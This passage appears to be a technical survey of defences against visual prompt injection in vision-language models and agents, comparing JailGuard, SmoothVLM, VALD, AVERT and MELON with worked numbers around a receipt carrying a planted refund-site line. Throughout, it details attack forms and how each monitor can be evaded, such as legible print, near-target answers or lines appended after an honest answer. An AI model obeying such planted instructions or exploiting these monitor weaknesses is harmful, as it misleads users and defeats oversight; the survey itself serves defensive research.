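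Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on 600 clean images and 400 image attacks against MiniGPT-4, a small model from 2023. Half of the attacks were perturbations of the image, and half moved the sensitive words of a harmful request into the image as legible text. JailGuard detected 88.25% of the attacks, and 74% of its flags were correct, which works out to 124 false alarms, or 20.7% of the clean images. The best rival method they tested detected only 34% of the attacks.

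Even so, one false alarm for every five clean images is a lot, and these figures may overstate how well the method works. The researchers discarded failed attacks, so the detection rate counts only attacks that worked. They also chose the alterations, the probabilities and the threshold using 70% of the data, then reported results on all of it. And the attacks in this test were meant to produce harmful content, whereas the line planted on the receipt is meant to produce an innocent-looking web address.

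Checking more copies of an image can catch more attacks, but it can also raise more false alarms. On a sample of 200 images, going from 2 copies to 32 raised the detection rate from 60% to 100%, but for most alterations accuracy peaked at 6 to 14 copies and then fell. A single odd answer triggers a flag, so each added copy gives a clean image another chance to be flagged. With a hypothetical 5% chance of an odd answer per copy, a clean image would be flagged 34% of the time with 8 copies and 81% of the time with 32. Answers can also differ because a question has many good answers. In the text version of the test, a request to suggest names for a group chat produced diverging answers without any attack.

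JailGuard can also miss an injection when every alteration breaks it, because it compares the answers for the altered copies with each other and leaves out the answer for the original. All eight copies of the receipt would then yield 23.40, while the original still yields the advertisement. Zhang and colleagues addressed the equivalent problem for jailbreaks by having JailGuard flag any case in which every copy draws a refusal. That rule doesn't help here, because a correct total contains no refusal, but including the original answer in the comparison would.

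### Voting

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes SmoothVLM, a defence based on voting. The attacker can set pixels to anything, but only within one small patch of the image, such as a sticker on an object. SmoothVLM blacks out randomly chosen pixels in each of several copies of the image, sorts the model's answers into hijacked and clean, and returns a random answer from the larger group. It adapts randomized smoothing, an older method for image classifiers, but needs 10 to 20 runs per image, whereas the older method could need 100,000.

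SmoothVLM cut the attack success rate to between 0% and 5% on 300 attacks that had all succeeded against the undefended models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, which are now dated. The repaired answers recovered the content of the original picture in only 67.3% to 95.0% of cases. Masking too few pixels could stop the attack but still leave the description wrong.

Sun and colleagues sort the answers by having a language model compare each one with the attacker's target text. This step would not work as described outside a laboratory, because a real defender doesn't know the target. The defender would have to group the answers by their similarity to each other or to the original answer.

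The mathematics of the vote is simple. Suppose that each of $n$ copies breaks the injection with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that $n$ is odd. The chance that most of the answers are clean is the sum, over every majority size $k$, of the chance of exactly $k$ clean answers:

$$\Pr[\text{majority clean}] = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}\;p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

In an invented example with five altered copies of the receipt and $p = 0.7$, the chance of exactly three clean answers is 30.9%, of four 36.0%, and of five 16.8%. The majority answer is therefore clean 83.7% of the time, compared with 70% for a single copy. With nine copies, this rises to 90.1%. But voting only helps if $p$ exceeds one half. At $p = 0.4$, a single copy gives a clean answer 40% of the time, a majority of five 31.7% of the time, and a majority of nine 26.7% of the time.

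The assumption of independence is doubtful because the copies all come from the same picture and go to the same model. Whatever lets the injection survive one blur will probably help it survive the next. The table keeps the average at 0.7 and changes only how the five copies fail. Its last column gives the chance that a monitor can raise a flag, which requires at least one copy to disagree with the hijacked answer to the original.

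| How the five copies behave | Majority clean | At least one copy disagrees with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Each breaks the injection with probability 0.7, independently | 83.7% | 99.8% |
| All break it (70% of the time) or none does | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| For two thirds of injections each copy breaks it with probability 0.95, for the rest with probability 0.2 | 68.5% | 89.1% |

When the copies fail together, four of the five add nothing. The third row is probably closest to real traffic. It mixes faint noise that almost any alteration removes with plain print that few alterations affect. The vote there does slightly worse than a single altered copy. It corrects the answer for nearly all of the fragile injections but only 5.8% of the sturdy ones, which the average doesn't show. A flag handles shared failures better than a vote does, because one copy with a different answer is enough to raise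 it, but that sensitivity also causes the false alarms described above.

### VALD

Eight or ten extra answers for every image is a high price when nearly all images are clean. Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, reduce it by running a cheap test first:

1. The early check makes ten altered copies, using crops that keep most of the picture, random pixel masks, blur and JPEG compression. It runs only the VLM's vision encoder on them, in one batch, and averages the similarity between each copy's vector and the original's. If the average is high enough, the model answers as usual.
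2. The late check handles the images that remain. The VLM describes the original and all ten copies, and JailGuard's divergence measure compares the descriptions. If they are close enough, the original answer stands.
3. In the repair stage, a larger language model, Gemma-3-27B, reads all eleven descriptions without the image and writes a new one from the content that most of them share.

Kadvil and colleagues set the first threshold using only clean images, so that about 95% of them pass. The defender therefore needs no examples of the attack. But the early check relies on the model's own encoder rather than its output, so a customer without access to the model's internals would have to run the compute-intensive late check on every image.

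The test used 1,000 everyday photographs, three perturbation attacks that make a model misdescribe a picture, and three small models:

| Model | False-alarm rate | Detection, MF-ii | Detection, MixAttack | Detection, M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 4.6% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 7.0% | 98.7% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

These figures are much better than JailGuard's, but the task was easier because every clean image was a photograph and every question asked for a short description. Most of the missed attacks seem to have been weak. When Kadvil and colleagues ran the repair stage on every image, including those that had passed the checks, the descriptions of attacked images hardly improved, so the checks had let through little that needed repair.

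Describing an image took 1.8 seconds without a defense. With VALD it took 1.9 seconds for an image that passed the early check and 22.9 seconds for one that went through every stage. If 95% of the images were clean, the average was 3.8 seconds. In the same researchers' tests, SmoothVLM took 52.7 seconds for every image. With 95% clean images, only about 57% of VALD's flags were correct, compared with 96% when half of the images were attacked. A false flag does little harm, because the user waits another 21 seconds and gets a rewritten description instead of a blocked answer.

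Like a vote, the repair stage can fail when most of the altered copies lead to the same error. In an example from Kadvil and colleagues, a picture showed two motorcycles, but the model reported three for most of the altered copies. The language model then wrote that there were three and attributed the reports of two to cropping. More copies would not have helped. Against M-Attack, the quality of the repaired descriptions rose steadily up to ten copies and fell at twelve.

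The thresholds also depend on the kind of picture. When the researchers applied thresholds set on one collection of everyday photographs to another, they still caught nearly all the attacks but flagged more clean images. The thresholds may transfer less well to images such as receipts, which differ from both collections far more than the collections differ from each other.

### Attackers who practise on altered images

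An attacker who expects a blur can look for a perturbation that survives blurring. M-Attack does something similar for cropping by randomly cropping the image during its search. Kadvil and colleagues scored LLaVA's descriptions by their similarity to human-written ones. Clean images scored 0.722, and images under M-Attack scored 0.360 with no defence. A version of VALD that used only crops scored 0.359, so cropping alone did not help. A version that used only blur scored 0.707, and the standard mixture scored 0.673.

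Sun and colleagues found the opposite for their patches. They optimised patches against random masking, and the success rate was still very low after 8,000 steps, which took about 50 minutes on one fast processor. They argue that a target of many words is much harder to hit through random changes than a single label. That may be true of patches and masks, but a failed search is weak evidence that no better search exists, and they concede that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to perturbations spread over the whole image. The crop result should count for more because the attack succeeded. It suggests that a defender should mix alterations and keep the mixture secret, although an attacker could presumably practise on a mixture too.

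### Disturbed answers and hijacked answers

A change in the answer does not show that the attack succeeded. If noise on the receipt makes a model call it a collage of text fragments, the noise has disrupted the answer without sending users to the refund site.

*VisInject* gives the clearest measurement of the gap. The researchers chose seven target phrases, including an invitation to visit a web address and a request for the user's card number. For each phrase, they computed images that push small open models towards producing it, whatever the question. They turned these images into faint noise, at most 16 steps on the 255-step colour scale, and added it to seven ordinary pictures. Four models answered 15 harmless questions about the clean and attacked versions of each picture, which produced 6,615 pairs of answers.

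A program counted an answer as disturbed if its text was less than 85% similar to the clean answer, as it was in 66.4% of pairs. An AI judge found a substantial change in 46.6%. The judge found at least a loose trace of the target in 50 pairs (0.756%), and two pairs (0.030%) contained the target phrase itself.

| Model | Disturbed, by program | Disturbed, by judge | Any trace of the target | Pairs |
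|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100.0% | 79.2% | 0.907% | 2,205 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100.0% | 56.2% | 0.952% | 735 |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.565% | 1,470 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.000% | 2,205 |

The 66.4% averages very different results across the models. BLIP-2 supplied a third of the pairs, and the noise never affected it, perhaps because it shrinks the image and compresses it into 32 vectors before passing it to the language model. On the other three models, nearly every answer changed, and about 1.1% of answers contained a trace of the target.

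A monitor that flagged exactly the disturbed pairs would raise about 4,390 flags, at most 50 of which would involve any trace of what the attacker wanted. Every flagged image was attacked, and a user who gets a garbled answer would like to know, so these would not be false alarms in the usual sense. But a security team that recorded each flag as a hijacking would be wrong about 99% of the time. To tell hijacked answers from merely disturbed ones, the monitor has to check what the answer says as well as whether it changed, for instance by looking for an address or a request that the question didn't call for.

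The number of answers counted as changed also depends on the measure. On Qwen2-VL-2B, the program counted every answer as disturbed, while the judge rated little more than half as substantially changed. A monitor that compares strings would flag many answers in which only the wording had changed.

*VisInject* compared attacked images with their clean originals and did not test a monitor. A monitor never has the clean original, only the attacked image and altered copies of it, which may all be disturbed in much the same way. All 6,615 pairs come from only seven pictures and seven phrases, and none of the models has more than 4 billion parameters. The scanned bill produced the most traces, 13 of the 50, but a photograph of a dog produced 8, and one bill can't represent documents in general.

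Some of the gap must also come from this particular attack. The conversion into noise tends to lose the exact words and keep the general topic, so an attack aimed at a card number led DeepSeek-VL to describe a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number and a bank. A more direct attack could produce its intended output more often. The figures establish that disturbance can be nearly universal while hijacking is rare, but hijacking isn't rare for legible injections, as the tool-call attacks by Chen and colleagues showed.

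### Print that survives and print that does not

The assumption fails for the receipt because its planted line is ordinary black print, which stays readable after a slight blur or recompression. The model therefore produces the same advertisement for every copy, and the check passes the hijacked answer because it is stable.

Chen and colleagues tried two such alterations as defences against their injected text: saving the image as a low-quality JPEG, and halving its resolution then scaling it back up. Neither brought the attack success rate close to zero on all three commercial models. If an injection still works on altered images, the model will often give the same injected answer for the copies in a consistency check.

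JailGuard's results look better than this at first. Half of the 400 attacks in its test used legible text and it missed only 47 attacks in total, so it must have caught at least 153 of the 200 text attacks. This may be partly because JailGuard rotates some copies by as much as 180 degrees, and MiniGPT-4 probably reads blurred or upside-down text badly. The text was also part of a harmful request, so missing a word in one copy may have changed the model's answer from harmful to harmless. JailGuard would have nothing to detect with a current model that reads the planted line in every copy.

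Altering the image can also change the answer when the document contains no injection. The total on a receipt may be in small, faded print, and a blur that removes an attacker's noise can also make the model read 23.40 as 28.40 or 23.46. If the monitor compares totals exactly, it flags an innocent user. If it uses a tolerant measure like JailGuard's, it ignores the misreading but also misses a near-target injection that swaps digits. In VALD's experiments, stronger blur and heavier JPEG compression gave better protection and did almost no harm, but the test images were photographs of subjects such as dogs and benches, which a model can describe without reading anything. On documents, the same alterations would make small print harder to read.

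Masking does no better, because a correct answer about a document often depends on one small area of print, just as a hijacked answer does. If the monitor covers the receipt one strip at a time, the advertisement disappears from the answer when the strip hides the planted line. But the answer also changes on a receipt with no planted line when the strip hides the total, so sensitivity to a mask can't distinguish the two cases. A correct answer about a photograph of a dog is less likely to change when one strip is covered, because the dog fills much of the frame.

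A larger planted line makes this worse. The attacker can choose the size of the print, and a line in letters twice as tall as the total will stay readable under almost any blur that hides the total. The model would then keep answering with the advertisement on copies far too blurred for it to read the correct answer, and a majority vote across the copies would select the injected one.

The check has a better chance of catching faint text. Chandwaney and Mukherjee's *Mitigating Visual Prompt Injection via Image Manipulation and Consensus Evaluation* proposes it for AI agents that work from screenshots. The system would simplify each screenshot, by posterising it or by turning every pixel black or white according to its brightness, and run the simplified versions alongside the original. If the outputs disagreed, it would raise a flag or ask the user. The proposal includes no measurements. In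 a black-and-white version, text with a brightness of 250 on a background of 255 would vanish because both would become white, while black print on a white button would remain. Only the original screenshot would then produce the hijacked action.

Simplifying an image to black and white can also make an injection clearer than it was in the original. If the cut-off is 128 and an attacker writes text at brightness 124 on a grey background of 132, the copy shows black text on white. A defender could vary the cut-off between copies to make this harder to exploit, and a person reviewing the copies might notice the text. None of this would help with the planted line on the receipt, which is already black on white.

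Agents' actions are harder to compare because they often contain a position. If a crop removes 20 pixels from the left edge of a screenshot, the correct click moves 20 pixels to the left. The monitor has to convert the positions back before it compares them, or it will flag every correct click. Tool calls that contain an address are easier to compare, since two addresses either match or don't. In form (d), though, a legible line would lead the agent to propose the same refund site for every copy, so the addresses would match despite the injection.

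## Does the answer depend on the user's question?

Blurring the receipt leaves its planted line readable, but a monitor can also keep the picture unchanged and check how likely the same reply would be if the user had asked something else. Suppose the user asks for the total and the model replies with an advertisement for the refund site. If the same advertisement would also be a likely reply to "What is the capital of France?", the user's question probably had little effect on the reply. A normal answer such as "The total is 23.40" would be a very unlikely reply to the question about France.

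This check assumes that an answer chosen by an attacker stays likely whatever the user asks, while an honest answer does not. For an image $x$, the user's question $q$, an unrelated question $q'$ and the model's answer $y$:

$$\text{hijacked: } p(y\mid x,q') \approx p(y\mid x,q) \qquad\quad \text{honest: } p(y\mid x,q') \ll p(y\mid x,q)$$

A monitor can ask the model $q'$ and compare the two answers, or it can calculate how likely the first answer would have been as a reply to $q'$. The calculation requires token probabilities, but it is more sensitive, because the first answer can still be quite likely as a reply to $q'$ even when the model gives a different one.

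### Scoring one answer under several questions

*AVERT* computes two scores for every answer. The first, question independence, measures how much of the answer's probability survives a change of question. Let $\ell_t(q)$ be the log-likelihood of the answer's $t$-th token, given the image, the question and the tokens before it:

$$\ell_t(q)=\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},x,q), \qquad s_{\text{QI}}=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[\ell_t(q'_j)-\ell_t(q)\big]$$

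AVERT uses $J=3$ fixed questions, including "What is 17 plus 25?" and "What is the capital of France?", and only the first $n=4$ tokens of the answer. At this stage, the model only scores the answer it has already given, without generating new text.

The score is usually negative, because most answers become less likely under a question they don't address. A score near zero means the question hardly affected how likely the answer was. For Qwen2-VL, AVERT flags scores of −1.98 or higher. At that threshold, the four tokens are, by geometric mean, 14% as likely under the unrelated questions as under the user's.

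The table is a worked example with two answers about the receipt. The third question and all the log-likelihoods are invented, and each entry is an average over four tokens.

| Question put with the receipt | "The total is 23…" | "Get your refund at…" |
|---|---|---|
| What is the total? (the user's) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| What is 17 plus 25? | −3.7 | −1.1 |
| What is the capital of France? | −4.5 | −1.4 |
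| How many days are in a week? | −3.9 | −1.0 |
| Question independence | −3.83 | −0.97 |

The three differences for the honest answer are −3.5, −4.3 and −3.7, which average −3.83, so the answer passes. The differences for the advertisement average −0.97, and the monitor flags it.

The four tokens don't contribute equally. The honest answer's −3.7 might be the average of −1.8 for "The", −5.2 for "total", −0.4 for "is" and −7.4 for "23". The word "is" is likely after "The total" whatever the question was, and tokens like this pull every score towards zero.

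### Removing what is unusual about the image

The second score, likelihood collapse, measures how much the answer depends on the unusual features of the model's internal representation of the image. It rests on the assumption that a perturbation has to push the model's activations in directions that are rare for ordinary images.

Text tokens receive information from the image through attention heads, components that take weighted averages of vectors computed from the image tokens. *AVERT* records the typical outputs of each head $h$ on 273 clean images. For a new image, it first compares the mean output $\mu^h(x)$ with the clean mean $\bar\mu^h$, then looks for directions $u$ in which the outputs have far more energy (mean squared size) than usual:

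$$w^h=(B^h)^{-1}\big(\mu^h(x)-\bar\mu^h\big), \qquad \lambda(u)=\frac{u^\top C^h(x)\,u}{u^\top B^h u}$$

$C^h(x)$ records the energy of the new image's outputs in every direction, and $B^h$ does the same for the clean images, with a small constant added for stability. If the clean energy in some direction is 2 and the new image's is 50 (invented values), the ratio $\lambda$ is 25, which makes that direction a strong candidate for removal. AVERT takes $w^h$ and the directions with the largest ratios, removes them from the image vectors in every layer, and scores the same answer again. If $\ell_t^{\perp}(q)$ is a token's log-likelihood after the removal, then

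$$s_{\text{LC}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\big[\ell_t(q)-\ell_t^{\perp}(q)\big]$$

where $\mathcal T$ contains the three tokens with the largest drops. They can come from anywhere in the answer, so a short advertisement at the end of a long reply still counts in full.

The researchers tested the underlying idea on attacks for which they had the clean original. Subtracting the average shift the attack caused stopped 90% of one type of attack and 54% of another, while removing a random direction stopped 8%. Much of the attack's effect therefore lies along a shared direction, but this accounts for only about half of the second type, so AVERT removes further directions as well.

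In one real example, a perturbation makes Qwen2-VL answer every question with a caption about zebras. The caption's question independence is −1.79, just over the threshold, but its likelihood collapse is 5.91, well above the threshold of 3.59. Removing the unusual directions made the three most affected tokens about 370 times less likely on average.

### Answering again instead of refusing

AVERT flags an answer if either score reaches its threshold:

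$$s_{\text{LC}}\ge\tau_{\text{LC}} \quad\text{or}\quad s_{\text{QI}}\ge\tau_{\text{QI}}$$

An answer that passes goes to the user unchanged. When the monitor flags an answer, the model answers the question again with the unusual directions removed, so the user gets a reply instead of a refusal.

The researchers set the thresholds from the model's answers to clean images, with a target of flagging at most 5% of them. They used attacks to compare versions of the test and to choose how many directions to remove. The evaluation covered four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and four sets of perturbation attacks. The attacks forced fixed text, leaked the user's question, appended spam or a web address to a helpful answer, or appended a tool call. Thirteen benchmarks measured what the defence cost on clean images:

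| Model | $\tau_{\text{QI}}$ | $\tau_{\text{LC}}$ | Attack success, undefended | With AVERT | Utility retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | −1.98 | 3.59 | 86.1% | 0.6% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −3.16 | 3.47 | 88.1% | 0.2% | 98.0% |
| LLaVA-Llama-2-13B | −1.32 | 1.25 | 90.1% | 0.1% | 96.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | −1.65 | 2.93 | 87.8% | 0.3% | 98.5% |

On the development data, AVERT flagged 99.5% of successful injections and 5.2% of clean answers. The first figure excludes attacked images that failed to hijack the answer. The second is close to 5% largely by design, because the development data include the answers used to set the thresholds.

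AVERT leaves most answers alone, which helps preserve accuracy on documents. A rival defence that redraws every image to remove noise stopped all the attacks, but Qwen2-VL's score on questions about scanned documents fell from 93.3 to 14.0 because redrawing destroys small print. With AVERT, the score was 92.6. AVERT did reduce accuracy on some text tasks, however. Qwen2.5-VL's score on a test of reading text fell from 86.1 to 76.8, so the model could misread the total on a falsely flagged receipt.

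Regeneration can also stop an attack without giving the user a proper answer, which the attack success rate doesn't measure. For attacks that had worked without a defence, an AI judge found that 59.5% to 70.4% of the repaired answers, depending on the model, were proper answers to the user's question. Many of the failures came from questions about objects that weren't in the picture. For example, when asked for the breed of a dog in a photograph of a baseball player, the model's regenerated answer was "Dachshund". With a refusal, the user would at least have known that something was wrong, so an operator who uses AVERT might do well to label regenerated answers.

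The whole procedure took 4.25 seconds per image, compared with 2.00 without a defence. Attackers who knew how AVERT works did better against it.

### How many clean answers to flag

Letting *AVERT* flag more clean answers stops more attacks, up to a point, but makes the model less useful. On Qwen2-VL, it stopped 78.6% of attacks when it could flag 0.25% of clean answers, and it retained about 99.7% of the model's usefulness, as calculated from the reported combined score. Above 5%, the share of attacks stopped levelled off at 99.8%, while usefulness kept falling, to 82.5% when AVERT could flag 30% of clean answers.

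Five per cent is therefore a sensible setting for these attacks. It is less certain to suit other attacks, because the curve flattens only once nearly every hijacked answer scores above the thresholds. If a new attack produced scores closer to those of clean answers, the operator would have to give up more usefulness for the same protection.

AVERT flags long honest answers more often than short ones. Multiple-choice scores barely changed, while scores on a set of 218 open-ended questions fell by 3% to 9%. AVERT's second score may contribute to the higher flag rate for long answers, since a long answer has more tokens from which to pick the three largest drops.

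### What the monitor needs to see

The likelihood-collapse score and the repair both require access to the model's internals. The question-independence score requires only token probabilities, but the monitor has to supply the answer and change the question, so the service must report probabilities for supplied text as well as for text the model has just written. Someone limited to token probabilities could use this score alone, but *AVERT* gives no detection rate for either score by itself, so it is unclear how much protection would remain.

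A monitor with access to the model's internals can also ask an unrelated question and ignore the answer. In *PIP*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) asked a small model "Is there a clock?" about each image and trained a simple classifier on the pattern of the model's attention to the image as it began to answer. On the kind of attack used in training, the classifier detected 96.5% of attacked images and flagged about 1% of clean ones. On a different attack, aimed at the vision encoder, it detected every attacked image but flagged 10% of clean ones. The attacks were meant only to make answers wrong, so these rates measure detection of perturbed images, not hijacked answers. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) extends the idea to many general prompts on encoders like CLIP.

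AVERT's tests covered perturbations, not legible text, and there is reason to doubt that the results carry over to text. Its 273 clean images include 40 documents and 40 scenes with text, so the printed line on the receipt may not register as unusual on the second score.

The first score has a different problem with printed instructions. An attacker can compute a perturbation that forces the same output under dozens of questions, but a printed line works only if the model reads it and acts on it. A model asked to add 17 and 25 doesn't need the receipt, so it might ignore the picture, answer 42 and give the advertisement a low probability. The advertisement would then look dependent on the question about the total. Questions that require reading the receipt, such as "What is the date?", might work better.

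### Running an agent without its task

MELON, a defence for text agents, solves this problem by telling the model to act on any instructions it finds. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, designed it for agents that read emails, files and web pages with tools. Before each proposed tool call takes effect, the system runs the model a second time:

1. It removes the user's task and the agent's earlier actions, but keeps everything the tools have returned, presented as the contents of one file.
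2. In place of the task, it gives a neutral prompt to summarise the file and carry out any instructions inside. Two worked examples show the model what to do.
3. It stores every tool call that the masked run proposes.
4. It compares the real run's calls with all the stored ones by cosine similarity, and stops the agent if any pair scores above 0.8.

If the user asked for the receipt's total and both the normal run and the masked run propose opening the refund site, the user's request can't have prompted that call. The masked run's calls need to be stored because, without a user task to work on, it may follow the planted instruction several steps before the normal run does.

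A call in the masked run alone raises no flag, because the real agent may have ignored the injection.

Zhu and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with 629 attack cases. The rates below are averages over four ways of wording the injection, except for the last two columns, which give the share of tasks completed with no attack:

| Model | Attack success, undefended | With MELON | Tasks completed, undefended | With MELON |
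|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.06% | 0.24% | 80.41% | 68.04% |
| o3-mini | 15.78% | 0.95% | 57.73% | 50.52% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.50% | 1.27% | 74.88% | 63.92% |

These models are old now. With the protection, GPT-4o completed about one-sixth fewer tasks, and MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls. The false-alarm rate was 9.28% (nine of 97 clean tasks).

In all nine cases, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from somewhere else, such as a to-do list on a website or a bill that needed paying. Zhu and colleagues argue that these flags are correct, because following instructions from an unverified document is dangerous. That seems fair for the to-do list but less convincing for the bill, since paying a bill means following the payment instructions printed on it.

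Their paper's title also calls the defence provable, but the proof covers a version that averages $n$ masked runs with different neutral prompts. If honest actions have an average similarity $\mu_B$ to the masked ones and the threshold is $\theta$, the chance of a false alarm is at most $\exp(-2n(\theta-\mu_B)^2)$. With $\theta=0.5$ and $\mu_B=0.3$, the bound is 0.03% for 100 prompts but 92% for one, and the experiments used one prompt at a time. The bound also assumes the masked runs are independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for altered copies of one image.

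Later tests suggest that MELON needs adjusting to each setting. *MetaPI* and *The Devil is in the Context*, both from November 2026, tested it outside the original experiments. For *MetaPI*, the researchers had to write new examples for particular benchmarks and exclude some kinds of tool output to reduce false alarms. In *The Devil is in the Context*, attacks designed to cover situations missing from a standard benchmark succeeded 20% of the time with MELON and 17.5% without it. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5%, so the difference may be a single case, but MELON evidently didn't help.

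### Influence and permission

Several newer defences for text agents measure the effect of the user's request more directly. *AttriGuard* (2026) divides tool calls into those that the user's task supports and those that untrusted content drives. *CausalArmor* (2026) deletes one part $X$ of the context $C$ at a time and measures how much the log-probability of an action $Y$ falls:

$$\Delta_X(Y)=\log P(Y\mid C)-\log P(Y\mid C\setminus X)$$

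Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent proposes opening the refund site and assigns that action a log-probability of −0.2. Removing the user's request lowers it to −0.3, while removing the planted line lowers it to −6.2. The request contributed 0.1 and the planted line contributed 6.0, which is the pattern of an injection.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a bill. The correct payment might have a log-probability of −0.2 with both the request and the bill, −5.0 without the request, and −9.0 without the bill, since only the bill gives the account number. Removing the bill lowers the log-probability by 8.8, while removing the request lowers it by 4.8. A legitimate action can thus depend more on the document than on the user's request, and a monitor that uses only the gap may flag it. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) is named for this confusion, in which a causal signal makes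 legitimate tool use look like an attack.

*AgentSentry* (2026) masks the user's request, as MELON does, but it also removes suspicious content while keeping the request, to test whether the agent still takes the action. In the bill example, the result depends on whether the cleaning leaves the account number in place. A monitor can also judge directly whether an action serves the request, which requires understanding the task, not just measuring influence.

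### What screenshots would require

Zhu and colleagues did not include images in their MELON experiments. They considered a benchmark of attacks on agents that browse with screenshots, but image-only attacks redirected GPT-4o in 1% of cases, which they judged too few to be worth defending against. Chen and colleagues report success rates of 47% to 85% on newer models, so that reason no longer applies.

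*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) lists the inputs a computer-use agent may receive at each step: a screenshot, a text description of the page, tool results, the user's task and the agent's own past actions. A masked run would keep the screenshot and drop the task and the past actions. But the screenshot often reveals the task. If the user asked for a train to Lyon and the agent has already typed "Lyon" into the search box, a model that isn't given the task might well click "Search" too, and the monitor would mistake the legitimate click for a hijacked one.

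Ordinary web pages also contain many instructions, such as buttons labelled "Accept cookies", "Continue" or "Sign in". A neutral prompt to follow any instructions would make the model press these buttons in the masked run. To avoid this, the prompt would have to make the model distinguish sentences addressed to it from the ordinary elements of a page, which is a large part of the original problem.

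The comparison of actions also needs work. MELON turns calls into text and keeps the arguments that matter for security, such as the recipient of an email. Clicks a few pixels apart may hit the same button or two different ones, so the monitor would have to identify the control under each click before comparing them. Addresses are easier to compare than clicks, so form (d) of the receipt attack is the natural place to start.

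### Injections tailored to the question

An attacker who can guess the user's question only needs an answer that suits that question. *Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes universal images, which force the same output under many prompts, from images computed for one prompt, which work only with that prompt. An image of the second kind should lose its effect under an unrelated question, and the forced answer would then seem to depend on the question as much as an ordinary answer does.

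One of *AVERT*'s four attack sets consists of images made for a single prompt, and AVERT still cut that set's success rate from over 90% to at most 1.3%. Much of this drop presumably comes from the second score, because it doesn't require the attack to work under other questions.

An attacker can also alter an image so that it changes the model's answers to a whole class of questions. *Answer It or Not?* (Bai, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used this method to protect privacy, adding faint noise to photographs so that BLIP-2 would answer "Unknown" to questions about names, ages or addresses and answer everything else normally. The model gave the forced answer to 93.0% of the private questions, and 92.4% of its answers to general questions stayed nearly the same. Most of the questions had not been used to compute the noise.

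An attacker could use the same technique to change only answers about money. A question about the capital of France would still get its usual answer, and the first score would be low because "Unknown" or a false total would be an unlikely reply to that question. Bai and colleagues did not test their images against AVERT. A defender could try to trigger the same injection by asking questions closer to the user's, such as the amount of tax on the receipt. But if the defender's question is too close, an honest answer to the user's question will also fit the defender's.

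Form (c) needs no such effort, because "The total is 32.40" answers the user's question and hardly any other. The correct answer does too, and it starts with the same three words. Question independence therefore offers no protection against a near-target injection of this kind, whether it comes from pixels or from a printed line.

### A line added after an honest answer

In form (b), the model writes "The total is 23.40" and then adds the address of the refund site. AVERT's first score covers only the first four tokens, which come before the address, so the answer in the table would still score −3.83 and pass.

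*Localize and Neutralize* describes a related problem, in which the first output token contains almost no information about an attack because the attacker's text opens with the same token as the answer the model would otherwise give. This matters for the paper's defence, which looks for the parts of an image that most influence the output, because examining only the first token is an obvious shortcut.

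*AVERT* does detect appended content. Attacks that added spam or a malicious address to a helpful answer succeeded in 87% to 99% of cases without a defence and in at most 0.9% with *AVERT*'s defence. The second score must account for most of this detection, since it can pick its three tokens from the added line. A customer who has only token probabilities would lose this protection.

That customer could score every sentence of the answer instead of just the first four tokens. But later sentences depend less on the question, even when no instructions were injected. After "The total is 23.40", the words "including tax" are fairly likely under any question, because the model scores them given the first sentence. The customer would therefore have to require stronger evidence before flagging later sentences, and an address might be one of the few things that stands out.

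Zhu and colleagues found the same difficulty when they tested MELON. When they compared complete responses instead of only tool calls, the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4o rose from 0.95% to 17.33%, because the surrounding text differed between the runs even when the calls matched. But comparing only calls leaves text unprotected, so MELON would catch an agent that opens the refund site but miss one that only recommends it. Among 66 attacks that got past MELON, 73% achieved their aim through what the agent wrote to the user, for instance by recommending an expensive purchase.

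### Honest answers that suit many questions

Some answers hardly depend on the question even when the model is not under attack. For example, "This is a receipt from a café" is a reasonable reply to "What is this?", "Describe the image" and "What did I photograph?". A weak model may even produce such a caption when the question has nothing to do with the picture, much as an attacked model produces its fixed text regardless of the question.

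The opening words matter most for AVERT, and many descriptions begin "The image shows a". Suppose the log-likelihoods of those four tokens under the question about France are −0.7, −6.0, −0.4 and −0.3. Only "image" is unlikely, but it brings the average down to −1.85. If the other two unrelated questions give similar averages and the average under the user's own question is −0.1, the score is −1.75, and the monitor flags an honest answer on Qwen2-VL.

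In *AVERT*'s tests, scores on a captioning benchmark fell by at most about 3% for three of the four models, while LLaVA's fell from 7.8 to 6.2. These scores measure the quality of the captions users finally received, not the number of flags, so regeneration may have hidden false alarms by producing another good caption.

Short answers can cause the same problem if the unrelated questions are badly chosen. "No" is a plausible reply to almost any yes-or-no question, so a monitor that replaces "Does the receipt include a tip?" with "Is there a clock?" would find the answer nearly as likely as before. Questions about arithmetic or capital cities avoid this because "No" doesn't answer them. The best replacement is a question that calls for a different kind of answer from the user's question, and a fixed list of three questions can't provide one for every user.

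## Does the action serve the user's task?

An agent that pays a bill relies heavily on the bill's contents, so a monitor that only measures influence may flag the payment. A monitor can instead judge whether the user's request accounts for the model's next action. Unexpected instruction-following occurs when a model follows an instruction to do something that the user's request neither asked for nor required. For example, a user who asks an agent to pay a bill may not mention opening the attachment, but the agent has to open it to pay. In the receipt example, the user asked for the total, and the model may have to enlarge the photograph to read it. The user didn't ask the model to visit the refund site, and finding the total doesn't require it.

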